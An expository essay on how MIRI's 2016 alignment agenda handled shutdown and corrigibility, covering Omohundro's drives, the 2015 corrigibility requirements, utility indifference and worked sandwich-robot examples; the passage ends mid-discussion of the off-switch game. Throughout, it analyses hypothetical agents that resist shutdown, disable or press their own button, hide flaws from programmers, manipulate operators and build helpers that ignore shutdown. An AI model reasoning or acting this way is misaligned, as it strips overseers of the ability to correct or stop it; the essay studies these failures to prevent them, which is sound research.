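# Shutdown and correction in MIRI's 2016 alignment agenda for machine learning systems

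## What shutdown and correction meant at MIRI before 2016

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and run them intend. In July 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. The paper lists eight research topics, all concerning machine learning, in which a system learns its behaviour from data or rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer. MIRI researchers had already spent two years on the narrower question of how to design an agent (a system that pursues goals by choosing actions) that lets its makers switch it off and change it. They called this property corrigibility. None of the eight topics has that name, but several include parts of the earlier question.

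Switching a machine off is normally easy, but an argument about goals gives reason to expect trouble with more capable machines.

### Why an off switch can count against a goal

Taylor gave an everyday example in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. A robot must get a sandwich into the room. Its objective function, the quantity it was built to maximize, is the probability that a sandwich ends up there. If it walks over and makes one, it succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, but a person might shut it off. A plan that first makes such an interruption less likely might succeed 99.9999 per cent of the time, so a system that ranks plans by this probability would pick it.

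Let *s* be the chance that the robot makes the sandwich if nobody interferes, and *q* the chance that somebody shuts it off first. The plan succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *q*), so anything that lowers *q* without lowering *s* raises the chance of success. A maximizer pursues even a tiny gain unless doing so reduces something else its objective function counts, and this function counts only sandwiches. Staying switched on matters only because a robot that is off makes no sandwiches, not because the robot fears death or values survival for its own sake. A reason to pursue something because it helps with almost any goal is called an instrumental incentive.

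Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made the argument in general form eight years before, in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper he posted in 2007 and presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. In the transcript of his talk (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however the system works inside. His example was a chess robot. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so that outcome scores very low by its own measure. If someone gives it a different goal, it also plays less chess, so it has a similar reason to protect its goal from change. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

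In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members telling him that he was anthropomorphizing machines, or that his logic held only for evolved creatures, or only for emotional ones. He answered that it holds for anything that tries to accomplish something, including committees and insect hives. He seems plainly right about anthropomorphism, since the sandwich calculation can be done without mentioning feelings. It is harder to settle whether real AI systems will rank their options by one consistent measure. Omohundro thought that competition and self-improvement would push them that way. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, and a system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. This was a prediction about how such systems would end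 up being designed, and in 2008 no system existed on which to test it.

### The four requirements

MIRI turned Omohundro's argument into a design problem. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether one could build a powerful system that has no incentive to resist correction. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 and announced it as the opening of a new problem area. The authors took it to a workshop in Austin the following January.

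The argument about altered goals applies even to a system intelligent enough to work out what its programmers really meant. Suppose that an agent maximizes some quantity U and learns that its programmers intended a different one, U*. It evaluates the proposed change by U, and by that measure the change is a loss. Understanding the mistake therefore gives the agent no reason to help fix it. The agent may even have a reason to hide its real objective until the programmers can no longer do anything about it.

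They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they named four things that this includes at the least:

1. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
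4. It must keep intact the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. Any new agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

Tolerating shutdown is a weak property without the other three requirements. The sandwich robot could stop promptly at every press of the button and still have talked its owner out of ever pressing it, so manipulation must be banned too. If the wire behind the button frays by itself, nobody can stop the robot even though it hasn't resisted. The robot is therefore also expected to keep the button working, though this requirement is worded as a "should" and the other three as a "must". And if the robot gives half its work to a second robot with no button, keeping its own button in working order does little good, because nobody can shut down the second robot.

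These four are informal. They are easy to confuse with five conditions listed later in the same paper, which apply to a mathematical model of an agent with one button. Researchers still use the five conditions, and Nayebi (2026) paraphrases them as a definition of corrigibility. But the button was only a small test case. Soares and colleagues called shutdown a brute form of correction and said they did not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents.

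They also explained why two obvious remedies do not work, and their reasons set the standard for much of MIRI's later work. One remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learns what people want. Suppose that programmers tell a system to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, trusting that they can complain if it does something alarming. The system has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but no reason to let anyone turn it off to stop it from drugging them. Learning corrects its estimate of what satisfies people, but the mistake is in the programmers' formula for what to learn, which the system protects as it would any other goal.

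The other remedy is to subtract points for deception, for blocking the button, and so on, but this leaves the motive in place. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, and loses points for whatever its objective function defines as deception, has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition misses. Omohundro had given a similar example in Memphis, where he argued that a system with a kind of revulsion against changing its own code may build a proxy that makes the change for it. Soares and colleagues added that running such a search is a design error even if the programmers feel sure that it will find nothing. They wrote that one does not fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

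MIRI's position was demanding, and an engineer might reasonably reply that many safe machines combine a hazard with a barrier, and that barriers often hold. MIRI's answer depends on the premise that a system smarter than its makers may find a gap that they could not. "Corrigibility" acknowledges that this premise fails for weaker systems. It is straightforward to program a simple agent to stop at the press of a button, and the problem begins only with agents able to consider disabling the code or manipulating people. The paper offers no solution for strong systems and describes the field as wide open, but it treats failure to produce corrigible agents as reason enough to abandon a project.

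### Corrigibility in the 2014 agenda

Corrigibility was one part of a larger programme, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The paper was first called "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", but MIRI changed the title in July 2016 to distinguish it from the machine learning agenda. Soares and Fallenstein divided the field into three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to state beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent helps its programmers improve it, given that early versions will contain mistakes.

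The first question belongs to highly reliable agent design, which took up four of the agenda's six research topics. These four include how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and how it can judge successors more intelligent than itself. Value specification covers the second question. A system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects because the formula for its goal left out "without doing anything bad." As in the corrigibility paper, intelligence alone would not make a system pursue what its designers intended. MIRI observed that people do not give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

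Error tolerance, the branch that covers the third question, is about preparing for failures in the other two. Under it, Soares and Fallenstein listed corrigibility as a technical problem, alongside utility indifference and domesticity. Utility indifference is a correction to an agent's objective function that would leave the agent no incentive to cause or prevent a press of its button. Domesticity is their word for getting an agent to have only a low impact on the world. The 2015 paper on corrigibility came first in MIRI's list of six supporting papers for the agenda.

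MIRI's researchers saw a reason to work on shutdown and correction early. Researchers might leave many hard problems to the first very capable AI systems. A system with almost any goal would benefit from better vision, for example, so it would contribute to computer vision in good faith. But researchers can't safely give any problem, including error tolerance, to a system that has an incentive to deceive the people who will read its answer.

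In a strategy update from the summer of 2016, MIRI reported that in 2015 it had made more progress than expected on two problems in reliable agent design, but only limited progress on error tolerance, which was less than it had expected. In the same update, MIRI made error tolerance and value specification the main focus of a new programme.

### Why MIRI wrote a second agenda

MIRI had announced that programme in May 2016, in a post by Taylor. The 2014 agenda made no assumptions about when human-level AI would arrive or what it would look like. Taylor thought that recent progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, justified a more specific bet, because it suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. In the preceding months, a deep learning system had beaten a human world champion at Go. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had long asked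 his colleagues "What if we succeed?" Taylor narrowed the question to the case where techniques like those of 2016 produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people in all areas of reasoning.

Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half of the research team, were to spend most of their time on this for at least a year. When the finished paper came out in July, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) again put the split between the two agendas at about half and half. Another motive was practical: few people in machine learning departments read work on logical uncertainty and game theory, and Taylor expected the new topics to make collaboration with them easier.

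The programme's target was task-directed AI, a system that carries out instructed tasks of limited scope. Taylor's examples were "build a million houses" and "cure cancer". Such a system differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, which tries to shape the world at large over the long run, for example one instructed to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of on reflection. People would help a task-directed system by clarifying the goal and checking its plans, though the system would do most of the intellectual work. Taylor hoped that such systems would be enough to avert global catastrophes, and that people could then build more ambitious ones under less time pressure. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, adds that a task-directed system might be easier to make safe because it can ask its user questions before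 and during the task.

Limiting the task does not alone remove the motive to avoid shutdown. A robot whose only task is to get one sandwich into one room still gains by keeping people away from its switch. The other half of Taylor's definition would help, which says that a task-directed system satisfices rather than maximizes, so it accepts 99.9 per cent as good enough and stops searching for something better. In 2016 nobody knew how to specify this reliably for a highly capable system, and the problem became one of the eight topics.

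Some of the agenda's direction came from outside MIRI. Taylor thanked Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano for seeding many of the initial ideas. Christiano co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda that appeared a month before MIRI's and stayed closer to present-day systems. He had written about agents that act on their users' short-term preferences, the common theme of the first three topics on MIRI's list, and MIRI took the name "informed oversight" from him.

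Taylor was candid about what the programme took for granted. In her talk she named three assumptions, and for two of them a fallback:

- Future AI systems will probably look like more powerful versions of present ones and rely on something like deep learning. Someone who doubts this may still think that the machine learning aspects are the easiest to study now and will not become irrelevant.
- AGI will probably arrive fairly soon, say within a couple of decades. Someone who expects it later may still put the early scenarios first because they are more urgent.
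- Building task-directed AGI is a good idea, and research on how to do it can make progress today.

She was not confident that all three were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. This is consistent with the institute keeping half its time for the older agenda.

Taylor and colleagues began with a familiar weakness of trained systems. A program that learns video games by maximizing its score will exploit any glitch it finds, and a better learner finds more glitches, so a more skilled program can play worse by the programmers' standards. Taylor and colleagues then restated the old problem of correction for machine learning. Programmers who discover a defect in a learner's objective function will want to repair it, and a learner that can represent this fact has an incentive to conceal the defect.

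For that reason they ruled out, as long-term answers, any method that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or being unable to think of a particular strategy. Christiano had supplied part of the motivation by arguing that if safety techniques do not scale with intelligence, a gap opens between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. Under this rule, a hidden off switch fails because the robot may find it, and a visible one fails if it works only because the robot has not yet thought of standing in front of it. An experiment in which a weak learner of 2016 let itself be stopped would not have met the standard unless the experimenters could show that the learner understood the switch and still had nothing to gain by blocking it.

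## Where the 2016 agenda put shutdown and correction

Taylor and colleagues introduce their list with an imagined case in which researchers ask a system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The researchers might approve if the system proposed to rent computing power and search broadly for remedies. They might disapprove if it proposed to build many robotic laboratories that would run experiments quickly but badly damage the biosphere. Russell had given two reasons to expect such problems. An objective function may not match human values, and a capable system has instrumental incentives to keep existing and to acquire resources. Taylor and colleagues respond with work on value specification and error tolerance, two of the three branches of the 2014 agenda. They admit that the line between the two is blurry, because people also value protection from programmers' mistakes.

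Some of their eight topics concern value specification, some error tolerance, and some both:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** training a system to notice when its training data do not settle a new case, and to ask a person.
2. **Robust human imitation:** training a system to do difficult tasks as a trusted person would do them.
3. **Informed oversight:** training a system to act in ways that help a person judge its actions accurately.
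4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** giving a system goals about the world itself, such as a sandwich in the room, instead of goals about what its camera shows.
5. **Conservative concepts:** teaching a system categories that leave out strange and borderline cases.
6. **Impact measures:** penalizing a system for side effects that its task does not need.
7. **Mild optimization:** getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal well enough.
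8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** designing a system that has no default reason to deceive its operators, compete for scarce resources and so on.

None of the eight is about shutdown by name.

### The one mention of corrigibility

The word "corrigibility" occurs once in the paper outside the bibliography, in section 1.2, where Taylor and colleagues compare their list with other research agendas. They write that the 2014 agenda discussed problems in value specification and error tolerance, and they give "corrigibility, a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives" as an example of error tolerance. Although the remark is about the older agenda, it shows that they thought corrigibility belonged under averting instrumental incentives in the new one. Almost any goal gives a system reason to gather money and computing power and to resist shutdown, so a general method for removing such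 incentives would also remove the incentive to resist shutdown.

In 2014 corrigibility had been the larger subject. Soares and Fallenstein opened the error tolerance part of their agenda with it and described it as a way of reasoning. They asked how an agent could reason as if it were incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways, and treated the shutdown button as a toy problem within that question. *Averting instrumental pressures*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed, lists its topic under corrigibility, the reverse of the order in the 2016 paper.

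Correction and instrumental incentives overlap, but neither subject fits entirely within the other. A system that buys far more computing power than it needs, but would stop as soon as anyone asked, acts on an instrumental incentive without resisting correction. A system that detects a frayed wire behind its shutdown button and does not report it fails one of the four requirements for corrigibility set out in 2015, though it may have no incentive to keep the wire broken.

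Shutdown itself comes up only in section 2.8, on averting instrumental incentives. Taylor and colleagues start from Omohundro's argument and warn that a system rewarded for shutting down when people want it to has a reason to make people want it. They cite two attempts to remove a specific incentive, Soares and colleagues' work on the shutdown button and a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. They think both have major shortcomings and would prefer a general method that removes many such incentives at once, including ones nobody has foreseen.

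For further research they propose to combine objective functions in such a way that people can switch the system from one to another. They set three conditions:

- The system has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch.
- It has an incentive to preserve its ability to update its objective function in the future.
- It has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the switch.

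Taylor and colleagues knew of no solution that met all three of their 2016 conditions. Soares and colleagues had earlier set five conditions for a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses it, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. The 2016 version merges the conditions about preventing and causing a press, and extends them from a shutdown to any change of objective function. This suits operators who want to repair a system, since they could give it a corrected goal as well as stop it. The 2016 version no longer mentions other agents that the system might build.

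Near the end of the section, Taylor and colleagues suggest systems that "know they are flawed". Such a system would want to shut down as soon as it realized that people were trying to shut it down, because it would consider people less flawed than itself. This revisits the 2014 question about corrigible reasoning without using the word "corrigible". The older work also appears outside Section 2.8, under informed oversight, where Taylor and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as research on systems that have no incentive to manipulate or deceive.

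### Correction under other headings

Taylor and colleagues also cite a problem of correction, the learner's incentive to conceal a defect in its objective function, in their case for the whole list of topics. They say this problem motivates two of the topics: averting instrumental incentives, which is the design of objective functions that avert such incentives, and mild optimization, which is the design of systems that do not "optimize too hard".

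The conclusion of "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" groups the topics by use. Ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight would help design systems that people can safely oversee and that consult people when necessary. Environmental goals would help design systems that pursue what their designers actually care about. Conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization would help design systems that "fail gracefully and admit of online testing and modification", where "online" means while the system is running. Averting instrumental incentives would remove reasons to deceive operators and compete for resources.

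The wording about modification resembles Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 description of corrigible agents as "amenable to online correction". Taylor and colleagues apply it to three topics, but they do not connect those topics with corrigibility in section 1.2 or explain the link in the sections on the topics themselves. Presumably they meant that a system with modest plans makes smaller mistakes, which leaves its operators time to find and fix them. That would make correction easier, but it would not make the system more likely to accept it.

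In its July post, MIRI divided the topics differently, according to whether they improve safety by reducing a system's autonomy. Ambiguity identification, human imitation and informed oversight do this to different degrees. A system might act mostly by itself and pause to consult its operators about high-risk actions, or it might do only what its users would do or tell it to do. MIRI thought pausing alone was probably too mild a restriction and strict imitation probably too inefficient. It described informed oversight as a more moderate approach. It intended the other five topics to make systems more reliable where people cannot feasibly oversee them.

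Averting instrumental incentives is one of these five, even though a shutdown button needs somebody to press it, because MIRI divided the topics by who makes the decisions while the work goes on. An operator who can't check each step of a plan may still see a bad result and want to stop the system, and it then matters a great deal whether the system has a reason to resist. MIRI described the topic as covering ways to prevent incentives "to treat operators adversarially", which is closer to the concerns of the 2015 paper than the topic's title is.

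The July post also has a chart that matches the topics of three agendas, MIRI's two and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Corrigibility does not appear in the chart on MIRI's website. The chart equates impact measures with the older agenda's domesticity and lists no counterpart for averting instrumental incentives. This is weak evidence that MIRI had lost interest, since utility indifference is missing too and MIRI was not sorting its topics very strictly. For example, the chart puts ambiguity identification under error tolerance, while Taylor and colleagues gave it as an example of value specification the same month.

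### What the May announcement said about shutdown

The connection with shutdown was easier to see in MIRI's May 2016 announcement than in the July paper. In the announcement, Taylor listed the same eight topics in a slightly different order and with some different names, such as "low-impact agents" for impact measures. Under the last topic, "averting instrumental pressures", she raised the possibility of a system with "no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown/suspension". The July paper's one-line description of that topic mentions manipulation, deception and competition for resources, but shutdown appears only in the full section.

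Taylor noted that a motive to stay switched on can lead a system to make large efforts and have large impacts, so impact measures and mild optimization would deal with some of the consequences. She still listed this topic separately because it may be possible to eliminate certain instrumental incentives completely, in a way that would apply even before solutions to the other two problems took effect.

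The sandwich robot in Taylor's talk can raise its chance of success by about a tenth of a percentage point by locking a door to keep people away from its off switch. An impact measure could outweigh that gain if it counted the locked door as an impact and penalized it heavily enough. A mild optimizer could settle for a 99.9 per cent chance of success and never look for the better plan. In both cases, the plan with the locked door would still score higher on the original goal, so the robot's safety would depend on the penalty or the limit working. A robot with no incentive to prevent its shutdown would not need either one to stop it from resisting.

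In 2015, Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for bad behaviour and asked instead for agents that never have an incentive to behave badly. Taylor's explanation is the best evidence that the 2016 agenda kept this standard, although she was tentative about whether she wanted such a system and whether it was possible.

### The four requirements against the eight topics

The 2015 paper's four requirements go beyond removing a system's incentives about its shutdown button. Taylor and colleagues do not compare their research topics with these requirements, so the judgments below are based on the wording of the two papers.

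| Requirement of 2015 | Topics of 2016 that bear on it | What they leave out | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Averting instrumental incentives; also impact measures and mild optimization, which can weaken a motive to resist | Active help, apart from the remark about systems that "know they are flawed" | Clear |
| Do not manipulate or deceive the programmers | Averting instrumental incentives; informed oversight; also environmental goals, which would remove one reason to fake success | Little, as far as the aim goes | Clear |
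| Repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage | None directly | Both the repair and the report | None |
| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system, including in any new systems that it creates | Averting instrumental incentives, through the condition about future updates | New systems and subsystems | Partial |

The 2016 agenda goes further on deception than the 2015 paper. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that does not mislead its programmers, and a system could meet that requirement by saying nothing, as long as its silence was not deceptive. Under informed oversight, Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that gives its overseer useful information even when this lowers the score for its own work.

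The 2015 requirement about repairs, already the most weakly worded of the four, has no successor in the 2016 agenda, possibly because the topic that took over most of the others is about removing incentives. A system with no incentive to interfere with its shutdown button has no reason to break the wire, but it would need a positive motive to repair it. The condition that a system should preserve its ability to update its objective function comes closest to replacing the requirement, because it could give the system a reason to maintain the machinery that makes the update. However, it does not cover other safety measures or require the system to tell anyone about a fault. Under impact measures, Taylor and colleagues do want a system to notify people of large impacts that its plans might have, but a broken safeguard is not an impact of a plan.

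The 2016 agenda partly replaces the earlier requirement about new systems. Taylor and colleagues mention that a general solution might remove the incentive to outsource computation to the environment. A system without that incentive would have less reason to build helpers, but if it built them anyway, the 2016 conditions would not require the helpers to accept shutdown.

The table omits ambiguity identification, human imitation and conservative concepts because they aim to reduce the need for correction. The four requirements are about how a system behaves towards people who try to correct it and towards the means of correction. Human imitation might bring some corrigibility, since a faithful imitator of a cooperative person would probably let itself be stopped, though it would be only as corrigible as that person.

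### Did corrigibility become four topics?

There is some support for the common account that MIRI's agenda divided corrigibility into four subproblems: mild optimization, conservative concepts, impact measures and averting instrumental incentives. In the "Negative side-effects" section of the talk that MIRI published, Taylor discussed the robot that someone might switch off and offered all of these except conservative concepts as responses. The paper's conclusion, where it mentions modification, adds conservative concepts to the topics that would make correction easier.

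The evidence against this account is stronger. The only sentence in the paper that mentions corrigibility puts it under one topic, not four. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda had introduced low impact as an alternative line of research to corrigibility, and MIRI's July chart matched impact measures with the older low-impact problem. The account also leaves out informed oversight, which belongs in it more than conservative concepts does, since Taylor and colleagues cite the 2015 paper under informed oversight.

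Three of the four topics also have a different origin. Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (March 2016) collected problems in building a system that can paint all cars pink without filling every place it could reach with pink cars. The list includes a safe impact measure and conservative planning, in which a system shown some burritos would make more by cooking and not by nanotechnology. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* has low impact, conservative concepts, mild optimization and querying the user among its subtopics. Both pages deal with keeping a task within its limits, which a system could do whether or not it let people switch it off.

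The four-part account probably owes something to Yudkowsky's later usage. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he set out to list principles of corrigibility for a limited system that carries out a single task or type of task. His list included low impact, "shutdownability" and quantilization, Taylor's method of mild optimization that picks at random among the better plans. In this broader sense, most of the 2016 agenda is about corrigibility. The older sense persists in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later essay by MIRI writers, which describes the 2014 proposal as one for AIs that reliably want to cooperate with their programmers. The essay presents cautious and conservative systems as a further hope, if designers first find a way to avoid harmful instrumental goals.

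A conservative concept of a sandwich would keep the robot from serving a toxic one, so its owner would have less reason to switch it off. If she tried to switch it off because of some other fault, the concept would not affect whether the robot let her.

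## Removing the motive to resist shutdown

Whether the robot lets its owner switch it off depends on how its objective function scores being switched off. The last of the eight topics, averting instrumental incentives, is about writing objective functions that give a system nothing to gain by resisting. Taylor and colleagues give the topic about a page, much of which refers to older work. The mathematics is in the 2015 corrigibility paper, where Soares and colleagues built an objective function of this kind and worked out how it fails.

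### One button and two objectives

The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Its programmers then either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may or may not amount to shutting down.

The programmers write two objective functions. The normal objective is a first attempt at stating what they want, so they do not fully trust it. The shutdown objective gives a high score for shutting down and a low score for anything else. The agent needs a single function to maximize, and the simplest way to combine the two is to count the normal objective if nobody presses the shutdown button and the shutdown objective if somebody does. An agent built this way shuts down after a press, because by then nothing else scores as well. The problem is that when the agent chooses its first action, it can still influence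 whether anyone presses the button.

Suppose the sandwich robot's normal objective gives 10 points for a sandwich, and its owner has a 10 per cent chance of pressing the button. The robot could disable the button first, which would take time and lower its score by 0.5 points. If being shut down is worth nothing, leaving the button alone scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and disabling it scores 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the robot disables it.

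Now suppose being shut down is worth 12 points. Leaving the button alone scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2, but a robot that presses its own button, again with a penalty of 0.5, scores 11.5. A robot that could not reach the button might do something alarming enough to make its owner press it. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems are general. For any penalized action that makes a press less likely, some shutdown reward is low enough to make the action worthwhile, and for any that makes a press more likely, some reward is high enough.

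With these numbers, the robot leaves the button alone as long as the reward is between 5 and about 10.6. If tampering lost the robot only 0.05 points, the range would shrink to between 9.5 and about 10.1. A more capable robot would presumably find ways to tamper that lose fewer points, so the only safe reward is 10, the amount the robot would earn by carrying on. The reward also has to change whenever that amount does. If the robot gets the chance to cater a wedding for 100 points and the reward is still 10, leaving the button alone scores 91 and disabling it scores 99.5.

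### Compensating the agent for a press

Soares and colleagues examined a remedy proposed by their co-author Armstrong. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it had turned against people. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so he looked for a way to make it indifferent to the detonation. In the 2015 model, this means that after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent receives extra utility exactly equal to what it lost from the press.

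For a given first action, let *p* be the probability of a press. Let *N* be the score the agent can expect from its normal objective if nobody presses, and *S* the score it can expect from the shutdown objective if somebody does. All three can change with the action. Without a correction, the expected score is

(1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*.

Utility indifference adds the amount *N* − *S* to the score whenever somebody presses. The expected score becomes

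(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*.

The probability of a press no longer affects the robot's choice. The robot now compares 10 points for leaving the button alone with 9.5 for disabling it, so it leaves the button alone, even if its owner is 90 per cent likely to press it. It does the same in the wedding example, where it compares 100 points with 99.5.

The robot also still shuts down after a press. The correction depends only on the first action, which is over by then, so it adds the same number to the value of every option left, and shutting down remains the best. Before the press, the robot behaves exactly like one that pursues its normal objective and believes that nobody will ever press the button.

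### What the compensated agent still does wrong

That last property causes the most obvious failure, because an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but it would not accept any cost or delay to do so.

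The sandwich robot does the same if it builds a helper. Suppose that building a helper that obeys the button, rather than one that ignores it, lowers the robot's normal score *N* from 10 to 9.99, and that a helper still running after a shutdown lowers the shutdown score *S* from 0 to −1,000. With the obedient helper, the robot's expected score is 9.99. With the disobedient one, the correction rises to 1,010 and the expected score is 10. The robot builds the disobedient helper because the correction fully offsets the lower shutdown score. In MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Soares added that such a system would approve software updates that delete all mention of the button as dead code.

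In the other failure, the agent raises *N*, the score it expects if nobody presses the button, by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly. It does this because it doesn't care how often the button is pressed, only which outcomes coincide with a press. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5 points from watching it. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin had landed heads, which makes *N* 10, so the agent builds the arm.

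The calculation that seems harmless with an arm and a coin can also favour worse plans. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that people would shut it down in those cases. Conversely, if the operators would shut the system down on seeing it achieve something that its flawed normal objective scores very highly, the agent would have a reason to change the operators so that they didn't press the button. The compensated agent would therefore gain most from stopping a shutdown when the operators had very good reason for one.

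Soares and colleagues thought that this second failure might be fixable if the agent reasoned counterfactually. Instead of estimating what is likely given that nobody has pressed the button, it would estimate what would happen if nobody pressed it, and building the arm would no longer seem to make heads come up. They considered the failure to prepare for a press harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it. Armstrong's own version avoided that failure, but it led agents to act as if they held false beliefs and so to accept bad gambles.

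All of this assumes that somebody can write the shutdown objective, which is also difficult. If the agent on the building site gets a shutdown signal, stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but dismantling everything it has started would keep parts of the agent running for days.

### The three conditions of 2016

Taylor and colleagues set three conditions for combining objective functions, and each rules out some of these failures. First, the system should have no incentive to cause or prevent a switch between the functions, which rules out the robot that disables its button, the robot that presses it, and the arm. Second, it should have an incentive to preserve its ability to switch, which the robot with the disobedient helper lacks. Third, it should have reasonable beliefs, meaning predictions, about how its actions affect the mechanism that makes the switch. A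 system that acts as if a press were impossible, or that gambles like Armstrong's agent, fails this condition.

Meeting all of these together is much harder than meeting any one of them, as the helper example shows. The robot ignores the −1,000 because the compensation adjusts to each action it might take. If the programmers fixed the compensation in advance, the damage would count again and the robot would give something up to get an obedient helper. But a fixed compensation goes out of date when the robot's prospects change, as in the wedding example, and the robot then has a reason to disable the button.

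It is also unclear how much weight an agent should give to preserving its shutdown switch. An agent that put this above everything else might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues saw a conflict here between two of their requirements, that an agent build only helpers that obey shutdown and that it otherwise pursue its normal goal, and they did not know how to resolve it.

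### The hope for one general remedy

Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would treat the incentive to resist a shutdown button as only one of many instrumental incentives, and they thought it would make confidence in a system much easier to justify. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which turns Omohundro's argument into a small mathematical model, provides part of the case for thinking that these incentives have a common source.

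The model divides a universe into regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources, which it can use elsewhere. It scores the final state of every region and chooses the plan with the highest total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then consider a region that the agent doesn't care about, meaning that the region's state doesn't affect its score. They show that if extracting the region's resources produces at least as much as it uses up, and if those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes something from the region. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there.

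In the Bit Universe example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip another bit from 0 to 1. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others. In a region with zero weight, the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, as long as there is enough to improve elsewhere. In a region with positive weight, it sets bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Anyone living in either region who cared about a particular pattern of bits would lose it.

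The model supports a general claim about resources better than one about shutdown. Its agent stands outside the universe and always finds the best plan, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that they can represent self-preservation only crudely, for instance with a rule that the agent loses its useful actions if some region enters a certain state. They close by asking, without answering, whether a highly capable machine could pursue a simple goal, such as curing cancer, without any incentive to amass resources or to resist modification.

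Taylor and colleagues hoped that a solution to the switching problem might extend to computing power, so that a system would have no incentive to change how much it had. Utility indifference does not look like a promising start. It works because the programmers can specify one event, a button press, and compensate the agent for it. They could perhaps do the same for another known event, such as the purchase of a server, but they can't write a compensation for an incentive they have not foreseen. A general remedy would have to change how the system makes choices, not only how it scores outcomes, and the 2016 paper has just one suggestion of that kind.

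### Systems that know they are flawed

The proposed system knows it is flawed and therefore defers to people who try to shut it down. In the same section, Taylor and colleagues discuss value learning proposals based on a similar idea. In these proposals, a system is uncertain about its goal and treats people as the source of information about it.

A robot that is unsure what its owner wants can have a reason to let her switch it off. Suppose it is about to serve her a peanut sandwich. It puts a 60 per cent probability on her wanting one, in which case serving it is worth 10 points, and 40 per cent on her being allergic, in which case serving it is worth −10. If the robot serves the sandwich regardless, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it leaves the off switch within her reach, and she presses it only when she is allergic, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues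 analysed such situations in 2017 as the off-switch game.

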